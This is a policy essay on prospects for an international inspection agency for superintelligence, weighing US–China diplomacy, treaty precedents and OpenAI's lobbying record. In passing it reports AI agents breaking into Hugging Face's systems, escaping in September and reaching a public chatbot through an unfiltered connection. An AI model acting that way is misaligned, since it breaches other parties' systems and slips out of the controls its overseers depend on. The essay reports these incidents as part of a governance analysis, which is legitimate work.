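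The administration has been building a domestic system. In June it invited labs to give security agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gave the agencies no power to block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). A week after the UN speech, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

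In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force told labs to report incidents, and in December it got the six companies to accept deadlines for their promises. According to Stan, the companies are due to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January 2027.

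Under the accord, companies write the standards and hire the inspectors, and nobody can impose a legal penalty. Washington can still stop a lab, as it did with Anthropic in June, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's unpublished rules for reviewing models as "de facto" licensing. The government seems fairly comfortable with government power over AI companies as long as no foreign body holds it.

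Parts of the American system would also obstruct an international inspector. Conner pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the unpublished rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, they might well keep out an international agency too. The June order set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models, according to Defense One (2026), whereas an agency would need a threshold that all its members could read. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the government's AI testing centre to report to it informally. A Chinese official would already have doubted that centre's verdict on an American lab, and this gives him another reason to doubt it.

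### What China wants

On 24 September President Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The day before, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Fu also warned countries against forming technological cliques, defended each country's right to choose its own AI, and promoted open-source models.

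In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at a summit in South Korea that autumn. It would help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards, and help poorer ones build up their own AI. In terms of the four powers, this amounts to some standard-setting and a lot of development aid, which is far from inspecting labs in China or the United States.

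This position suits a country that is behind. Limits at the frontier would restrict the leader most, and free Chinese models win users abroad whom American companies want as paying customers. Xi may still be sincere about safety, since a government can believe in a policy that also benefits it. The United States could test his sincerity by offering China inspections in both countries, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in doing so.

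China's enthusiasm for open-source models would be a problem for an agency. Inspectors can examine a published model more easily than a secret one, but they can't restrict its release once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### What the two leaders agreed

At the September summit Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

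They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump again rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Yet Trump also said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary (Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)), though he gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which either government could claim to be doing already.

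Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, reported the most specific result of the talks. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The agreement would extend a 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise came with any means of checking it, and it's hard to imagine one, since an inspector would have to watch military commanders at work.

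The channel is probably more useful than the promise. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, so that leaders could ask about an alarming event before reacting to it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation could matter a great deal, though each side would still choose what to tell the other.

### Britain, France and countries without frontier labs

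Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place to negotiate than a group made up only of willing countries, but it works by consensus and has no inspectors. When Britain hosted the G20 in April 2009, less than seven months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. This suggests the G20 can act quickly, although the leaders had just seen the banking system nearly fail, and the Board can't compel a country to adopt its standards.

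France convened the Council's meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and called for international regulation. President Emmanuel Macron has a second project, a "third way" in which countries that don't want to be vassals of a great power would pool their money and computing resources to build a leading open-source model. This project fits poorly with regulation because, if the model reached the frontier, France would be helping to publish the kind of system that an international regulator might want to keep under control.

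France also launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

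Countries with no frontier lab were among the most worried. "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe," said Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wanted to regulate technology companies as well as AI. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, feared that AI would begin making battlefield decisions before his country had peace. These governments would be exposed to a disaster they had no part in causing and have the least power to prevent.

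### What the existing bodies can do

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss rules. The panel assesses risks and opportunities but has no right to inspect labs. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027.

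The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants to go further. In September he said Cold War rivals had recognised that they had to manage a shared existential risk, and that AI required a response on the same scale. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so the deadline will fall after he leaves office.

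| | Sets standards | Inspects | Judges compliance | Responds to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | No, it assesses evidence | No | No | No |
| **Global Dialogue** | No, governments discuss them | No | No | No |
| **Paris Call** | Shared promises, but no common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No | No |
| **US–China channel** | No | No | No | It can carry a complaint |
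| **White House accord** | Companies, together | Auditors whom the companies hire | Auditors and board committees | Companies fix their own problems |
| **Guterres's framework** | Countries would, by late 2027 | Independent oversight, not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The right-hand column is nearly empty. Governments have created forums for discussion, and some have accepted limited outside testing, but none has agreed to penalties.

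### Who would punish a country with a veto?

Suppose the agency found that an American lab had trained a model above an agreed limit, and the American government refused to stop it. If the agency were modelled on the IAEA, its board would refer the case to the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, a country must abstain from votes on its own disputes when the Council is recommending a settlement, but not when it is ordering sanctions or authorising force. The United States could therefore veto any such action against itself, and so could China, the other country where enforcement matters most.

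Members of an international organisation can do part of the Security Council's job themselves by deciding who broke the rules. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. An AI agency could be set up this way from the start, with technical staff who publish their findings and a board that decides by majority. No single country could then veto a finding, but the penalty would still be weak, because losing its voting rights at the OPCW did not make Syria's government give up anything it wanted to keep.

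Arms control treaties between the superpowers mostly had no judge to rule on violations. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying too. This threat deters cheating only if the honest side finds out in time to catch up, and with AI that time may be short. Carrying out the threat can also end the limits for both sides. The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and left the treaty in response in 2019, after which neither country had any limit on such missiles.

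### Could the supply of chips do the job?

Altman suggested in 2023 that the United States could use its power over chip makers to make other countries comply. Cutting off a country's chip supply would hurt it and wouldn't need the Security Council's approval, but this would be effective against almost every country except the United States itself.

It would also work slowly, because a country that loses its supply keeps the chips it has. Suppose it has a million chips and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Two years after the cut-off, those chips could do what would have taken 36 million at the start. If other countries doubled their stocks every year, the cheat would fall behind them by a factor of four, so the cut-off would still be a real punishment for a government that wanted to win a race. But it wouldn't stop that government from building something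 dangerous, and an agency meant to avert a disaster would need to do that.

China has another reason to dislike the idea, because the United States already restricts its access to chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American curbs. A threat to withhold chips only deters a country that would otherwise receive them, so China would lose little by breaking the agency's rules if it already can't buy the best chips.

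The United States could offer to sell China more chips on condition that they went to declared data centres that foreign inspectors could visit. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn where some of it was. Many American officials would probably call this a terrible bargain because it would strengthen a competitor. Whether they were right would depend on how much they feared China compared with AI.

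### Inspection or exemption?

The nuclear powers' exemption from compulsory inspections is an obvious precedent for the United States and China to cite in seeking their own. That exemption made some sense in 1968, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's main aim was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. But if the danger is that a leading lab loses control of its own system, exempting the two countries would exempt the labs where that is most likely to happen.

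A narrower exemption is more plausible. The United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol with an exclusion for anything related to national security. Governments might similarly admit inspectors to commercial labs but not military ones. Today, that would open OpenAI and its main rivals to inspection. But a government that objected to an inspection would have a reason to move the work to a military base or declare a company's most capable model a defence project.

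The treaty banning chemical weapons is the best evidence that great powers will accept more than this. It took effect in 1997 and has no exemption for permanent members of the Security Council, so inspectors visit chemical plants in the United States, China and Russia, and companies with trade secrets accept the visits. Even so, the American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Members can demand a surprise inspection of another member, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

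Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the 1972 treaty that bans them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. For inspectors, AI is more like biology than chemistry, because a small laboratory can do forbidden biological work with ordinary equipment and then clean up.

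### What would everyone else get?

Most countries have no frontier lab to inspect, so signing would require little of them at first, but they would give up the right to build one later free of outside control. Many of them already feel cheated over the disarmament they were promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they will probably want to receive benefits sooner this time.

Access to AI is the natural incentive for countries to join, but they can already get it without an agency, as Carl Robichaud pointed out in 2023. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits, and China gives its open models away. The agency would need to offer something that neither the United States nor China does, such as computing power that no superpower can switch off, or early warning when a lab loses control of an AI agent.

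It could also give these countries a vote on its governing board. Guterres argued that the countries that have the technology bear more of the responsibility for it, and a vote would give the others a formal way to hold them to that. The United States would have more to lose from this than a small country would, because if every member had an equal vote, countries with no labs could set the limits for countries that have them. A workable board would probably reserve seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA's does for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and require some support from both those states and the other members for a major decision.

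### The case that it can't be done

Someone who thinks the agency is politically impossible could argue like this:

1. The agency can't control the danger unless it covers the United States and China.
2. Nobody can force either of them to join.
3. Joining would mean showing valuable secrets to inspectors who might pass them to the other side.
4. Neither will accept that while it thinks that it can win the race, or that the other might.
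5. Neither will change its mind before superintelligence arrives.

The agency almost certainly needs both countries, and nobody can force a superpower to join. The EU can already demand documents from American companies that sell there, which gives outsiders some leverage over them. That leverage is weakest over a model that a lab uses only internally.

Protecting secrets is partly a technical problem. Testing models on a sealed machine inside the lab would reduce, but not eliminate, what a spy could learn, and governments tend to assume the worst about each other's inspectors. In the 1987 missile negotiations, American officials demanded the right to inspect almost any site at short notice, then backed off when the Soviets seemed ready to agree, partly because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants.

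The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the two governments could come to want an agreement, and whether they could do it in time.

### When rivals let inspectors in

Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspection for decades as a licence to spy, and in November 1983 their negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty four years later, despite what had looked like convincing reasons to think one impossible. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The earlier refusals were sincere, but each government held out only as long as it thought it was better off without an agreement.

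Altman made the same appeal to the Security Council, saying that countries that compete and don't much like each other had come together before over a powerful new technology. He is right about the history, but the missile treaty was an easier case than AI for two reasons. Inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. Each side also kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, so it could still have defended itself if the other had hidden a few dozen missiles. A country that cheated on a superintelligence agreement might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

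Whether fear leads governments to cooperate also depends on what they fear. Fear of nuclear war gave both governments a reason to cooperate, because a war would have destroyed them both. But a government that mainly fears losing a race will speed up as it gets more frightened. Trump's remarks at the UN were almost entirely about staying ahead. Supporters of the agency have to persuade him or his successor that an American lab could lose control of its own system, and that beating China would not help if that happened.

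The incidents of 2026 seem to have persuaded him a little. ABC News reported in September that he was still calling fears of AI a "hoax" while promising a new force to deal with it. By the end of that month he had signed an accord that asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into other people's systems, and by November he was talking about joint guardrails. He moved quite a long way in two months, but none of these steps included an international inspector.

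A worse incident might move him further, but even a terrifying one may not be enough. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow tried to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to inspect seven suspicious underground events a year and the Soviets would allow only three, so the 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each government could check from outside the other's territory. Both went on testing underground for almost thirty years.

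### Is there enough time?

Past agreements give a rough idea of how long governments take.

| | Beginning | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA** | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Statute, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | UN resolution asking for a treaty, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| **Chemical weapons treaty** | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
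| **Intermediate-range missile treaty** | Talks resume, March 1985 | First inspections, July 1988 | 3 years 4 months |
| **Financial Stability Board** | Lehman's collapse, September 2008 | April 2009 | Under 7 months |

The missile treaty put inspectors in the field faster than any of the others. If Washington and Beijing began serious talks in December 2026 and moved at that speed, inspections would start in about April 2030. In February, Altman forecast that early superintelligence would arrive around 2028. The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that every author thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. On either forecast, the inspectors would come too late. Waiting for a more sympathetic American president wouldn't help,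 since the next one takes office in January 2029.

These forecasts could easily be several years too early, in which case an ordinary negotiation might be quick enough, but it would be reckless to count on that. A deliberate slowdown would also give negotiators more time, which is a reason to agree on one first and finish the agency's rulebook afterwards. However, rivals would have to trust each other during the slowdown with hardly any inspectors.

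Governments can start monitoring before they finish a treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not taken effect, because the United States and China, among others, never ratified it. Its members built a worldwide network of monitoring stations anyway, and the network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could start keeping a shared record of the chips and chip-making machines that their companies sell, even before governments agree on who would punish violations. Keeping records would anger the US government much less than withholding supplies, and an agency that began work in 2030 could use the records to decide where to send its first inspectors.

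## Does OpenAI's own conduct fit its call for an agency?

Altman reportedly told his staff that he preferred an agency with binding rules, and also that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. A lab could say both things whether it honestly wanted the agency or expected it never to exist, so OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its intentions than Altman's statements.

### A race between two labs

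Suppose two equally advanced labs each decide whether to hold back, by delaying a model until they understand it, or to push on. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The rival holds back | The rival pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab holds back** | 3 | 1 |
| **The lab pushes on** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the lab gets 4 by pushing on and 3 by holding back. If the rival pushes on, the lab gets 2 by pushing on and 1 by holding back. So the lab does better by pushing on, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both push on and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

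An inspector can change the result. Suppose she catches a lab that pushes on with probability p, and the lab then pays a penalty F. Its expected loss is p × F. Pushing on gains the lab exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so holding back becomes the better choice once

p × F > 1

To deter breaches, the penalty must be above 2 if an inspector catches half of them, and above 10 if she catches a tenth. With a penalty that high, both labs hold back, neither is penalised, and each gets 3. Even a selfish lab would vote for this inspector and keep pushing on until she arrived, which is more or less the position Altman reportedly took. But a shared limit with no inspector or penalty, like the one in OpenAI's November post, leaves the expected penalty, p × F, at zero and changes nothing in this game.

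### What the game leaves out

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If winning the race gave a lab permanent control of superintelligence, pushing on alone might be worth 100 instead of 4, and p × F would have to exceed 97. Probably no fine is that large, so somebody would need the power to switch off the lab's computers. The game also leaves out gains and losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

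Real labs decide again every month whether to hold back, and they can see part of what their rivals are doing. Each could offer to hold back for as long as the other did, which can work without an inspector if both notice cheating quickly. A lab with a clear lead can also wait for a while without falling behind. ABC News reported that Altman told the Security Council OpenAI was not locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. That fits with what he reportedly told his staff only if OpenAI could pause briefly, but not for long, without losing much ground.

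Fear of catastrophe would also change the numbers. According to Stanciuc, Altman told the Council that catastrophic risk was unacceptable whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. A lab that took this literally would hold back even without inspections, because winning the race is worth nothing to a company that destroys itself along with everyone else. But Altman may think a careless rival would be more dangerous than OpenAI, so falling behind would make everyone less safe. That could be true, but every lab can make the same argument about its rivals.

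An observer who wants to know whether OpenAI is sincere should look for steps that an insincere lab would avoid. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is sincere. If a sincere lab would be twice as likely as an insincere one to take a certain step, seeing OpenAI take it should raise her estimate to 67%. She learns almost nothing from a speech in favour of an agency, since both kinds of lab would give it.

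### The steps OpenAI could take alone

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of what an agency might later require. OpenAI could do this without a treaty or its rivals' consent, so its record here is a fair test of whether its conduct fits its call for an agency.

| | What OpenAI had done by early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | Promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month | A deadline for finishing the audit |
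| **Access for evaluators** | Made voluntary agreements with American and British government testers | A right of access that OpenAI could not withdraw |
| **Compute reporting** | Published perplexity scores, which measure models instead of compute | Regular public figures for training compute |
| **Incident disclosure** | Revealed the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape | An outside rule on what to report and when |

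OpenAI has done the most on incident reporting. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents, but the Hugging Face break-in fell outside its disclosure rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, though Hugging Face could presumably have gone public itself. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI was also developing a framework for reporting serious cases of misaligned behaviour.

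OpenAI has given outside evaluators real access, but it can revoke that access. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said it was among the first companies to make voluntary agreements with the American and British testing bodies. Those bodies can find problems, but the agreements don't give them the power to stop a launch. Reuters found that OpenAI has also sought significant control over what evaluators publish. For Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test before wider use inside the company. An agency might well impose a similar rule, but OpenAI runs this test and judges the result itself.

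OpenAI's record is weakest on compute. In 2023, its leaders hoped an agency could track compute, but in March of that year the company withheld GPT-4's training compute from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. The June 2026 agenda supports disclosure of data centres' electricity use, with exceptions for trade secrets, but doesn't mention reporting the compute used for each model. European officials probably know more than the public does, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify them of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because the law requires this notification, it is little evidence of what OpenAI would disclose voluntarily.

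OpenAI could go further without waiting for others, for example by signing a contract that lets an outside evaluator delay a launch and publish the reasons. Such a contract would put OpenAI at a disadvantage if its rivals signed nothing similar, so the lack of one doesn't prove that OpenAI is insincere. Publishing compute figures would put it at much less of a disadvantage, and Anthropic's disclosure in December that it trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations makes it harder to argue that such figures must stay secret.

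### Lobbying in Europe

OpenAI was already trying to soften a binding law when its leaders proposed the agency. Citing documents it had obtained, *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. A high-risk label would have brought much stricter requirements. OpenAI argued that the risk depended on how people used the system.

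On 24 May 2023, two days after the post on governing superintelligence, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's defence is fairly good on the substance. GPT-3 was nowhere near superintelligence, and the 2023 post called for light rules for systems below the threshold. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says it was the first American company to do so. But Altman's threat to leave suggests how OpenAI might treat an agency whose rules it disliked. One country could struggle to hold a company to strict rules if the company can move elsewhere, which is a good argument for making the rules international.

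### Which American laws did OpenAI support, and when?

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI said the federal government should set such rules. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it applied strict standards based on a model's size without sufficiently considering whether the model was used in a risky setting.

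Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 OpenAI supported a plan in Congress to stop states from passing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it. OpenAI also lobbied against California's SB 53, which covers AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to avoid duplicating other democracies' safety requirements and noted that it had said it would sign the EU code. OpenAI usually wanted less from whichever level of government was about to act, since it was telling states to leave rules to others in the same year that Altman told Congress that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

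As late as April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. It warned again about a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Employees objected. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. According to Zvi's summary, the blueprint OpenAI published in June proposed liability with no blanket exemptions.

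OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. This was a substantial change from a year earlier, when it had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no such framework.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But Constantin noted that OpenAI defined reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The September incident, in which an agent used an unfiltered connection to reach a public chatbot, might well have fallen outside that definition.

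OpenAI endorsed two California bills on AI auditing on 9 September, the day Governor Newsom signed them. That was too late to affect the legislature's votes, though it could still have reassured Newsom, who had vetoed an AI bill before. The laws are also modest. According to Xinhua, one sets criteria for designating independent assessors and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. They govern who may carry out audits but don't in themselves require a lab to hire an auditor.

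Six days later OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to accept independent audits. This was the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support is better evidence of sincerity than the California endorsements, because Congress had not yet voted and OpenAI itself would have to accept the audits.

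### The super PAC

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates. Investors and technology executives set it up in 2025. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The group spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law that OpenAI now holds up as a model.

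Brockman and his wife gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The group said they would give another $25 million in 2026, but Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to do so. This became public on 30 September (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman had said he gave the money in a personal capacity. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct this one.

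OpenAI was not fully separate from Leading the Future. Transformer reports that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on creating the group, though OpenAI says he has no current involvement. The head of an affiliated organisation told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four bodies funding his project. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had given money. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the affiliate doesn't have to name its donors.

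The donation was private and not company policy, but Brockman, OpenAI's president, later signed the November post calling for limits on superintelligence, even though his money had helped candidates who opposed stringent rules. In May he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and in his June message he said he felt terrible that it had become such a distraction for staff. He may also have changed his mind about regulation, although the only reason he gave for stopping his donations was the distraction.

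### Pressure from the staff

In July, a group of OpenAI employees promised more than $200,000 of their own money to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that rivals Leading the Future, according to Stan. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, according to the business magazine Inc. (2026). The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, while Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million.

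The researchers' influence depends less on money than on how hard they are to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that by October they were openly challenging executives and complicating the labs' negotiations with Washington. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. A company spokesperson said that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drove its positions. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credits the staff with Brockman's change of course.

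If the employees are right, Altman's sincerity matters less than it seems, because OpenAI's position depends partly on which staff it needs to keep. Its support for rules could last as long as top researchers are scarce, but it could weaken if OpenAI needs them less, and the company is trying to automate AI research.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three belonged to the safety team and had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three answered the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. A lab has to protect its secrets, and the public evidence doesn't establish who was right. But an inspector would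 rely on employees like these to explain what had happened, and the firings may make other staff more careful about what they tell outsiders.

Altman gave his talk about two weeks later to a workforce that had been demanding stronger rules, so he had a reason to stress the most cooperative of his three options.

### What OpenAI has given up

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it has stopped work it wanted to do. It slowed Astra in August and paused its latest models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of compute, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In the two-lab game, this corresponds to a lab holding back for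 a while without knowing whether its rival will.

An insincere company might also have paused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's systems and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within a week of their calls to "pace the frontier". A company can release a finished model while slowing the development of the next one, but the releases suggest that the slowdown was limited.

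OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores is harder to explain by self-interest, since competitors could see how its models compared with theirs, though investors could also see how quickly the models were improving. The scores and the pauses should raise an observer's confidence somewhat, but neither shows that OpenAI would stop if an outsider told it to, as an agency would require.

### Would an agency protect the leading firms?

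OpenAI's support for an agency might be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, because a large company could comply with the agency's rules more easily than a smaller competitor. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wanted in California could form a "moat" around established firms. His objection probably isn't self-serving, since his company specialises in systems for controlling AI and might profit from stricter rules. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

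OpenAI made the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." If monitoring and audits cost every regulated lab $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.25% for one earning $20 billion.

OpenAI's usual reply, as in the 2023 post, is that projects below the threshold would be exempt. This protects most startups well, but not a challenger trying to catch up, because it would have to cross the threshold and take on the burden of regulation just as it becomes a threat to the leaders.

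Altman also told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support developers of both open and closed models, but he didn't say how. An agency could avoid much of this lock-in if governments paid the inspectors, as they do at the IAEA, and if it gave new entrants free testing and secure facilities.

Unlike expensive procedures, a cap on capability would help challengers, because it restricts the leader most. Whether OpenAI pushes for the cap as hard as it pushes for the procedures is therefore relevant to concerns about regulatory capture. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI called for limits on capability but gave no figure for them.

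The Decoder criticised the principles Altman published in April on similar grounds. He contrasted power held by a few companies with power spread among the people, but did not offer a varied market of competing providers as an alternative. Under those principles, everyone could have access to powerful AI and still depend on OpenAI for it. An agency that kept several independent labs in business would guard against this better than the merger would, so Altman's reported preference is slight evidence against the charge that he only wants to entrench his company.

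### A cheap thing to support

Critics can also argue that OpenAI supports the agency because it is so unlikely to be created. Trump had already rejected global control of AI, so Altman could back the proposal without much fear that it would happen.

The expected cost of endorsing a rule is roughly the cost of the rule multiplied by how much the endorsement raises the rule's chance of becoming law. To use invented figures, suppose an international agency would cost OpenAI $10 billion in delayed products, and Altman's support makes it 0.01 percentage points more likely. His support then has an expected cost of $1 million. If a state law would cost OpenAI $100 million and the company's backing makes it ten points more likely, the expected cost of that backing is $10 million. Support for a modest bill can therefore be more convincing than support for a world agency.

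Calling for an international agency can also delay nearer rules, if a company keeps saying that rules should come from somewhere else. OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 fits the suspicion that it was doing this, but its record since the summer of 2026 fits much less well. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require outside assessments, but that California should go ahead in the meantime.

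Among its ideas for the future, the June agenda also suggested that policymakers start to consider international bodies to coordinate on frontier risks and security incidents. It did not mention inspections. OpenAI could easily have proposed an inspector in this document if it wanted one.

### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic has generally supported regulation earlier than OpenAI. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and proposed a national transparency standard instead. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, while OpenAI was lobbying against it. Anthropic also gave $20 million for public education about AI policy to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future.

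Anthropic's proposals are stronger than OpenAI's on the power to stop a model, where OpenAI's are vaguest. Amodei wants an agency that can block unsafe models, and Anthropic's draft legislation would let the Commerce Department step in during training as well as after release. OpenAI has backed compulsory tests and audits, but not a power to block a release. A lab also risks more by requesting a national power to stop it than an international one, because Congress could create the national power without China's agreement.

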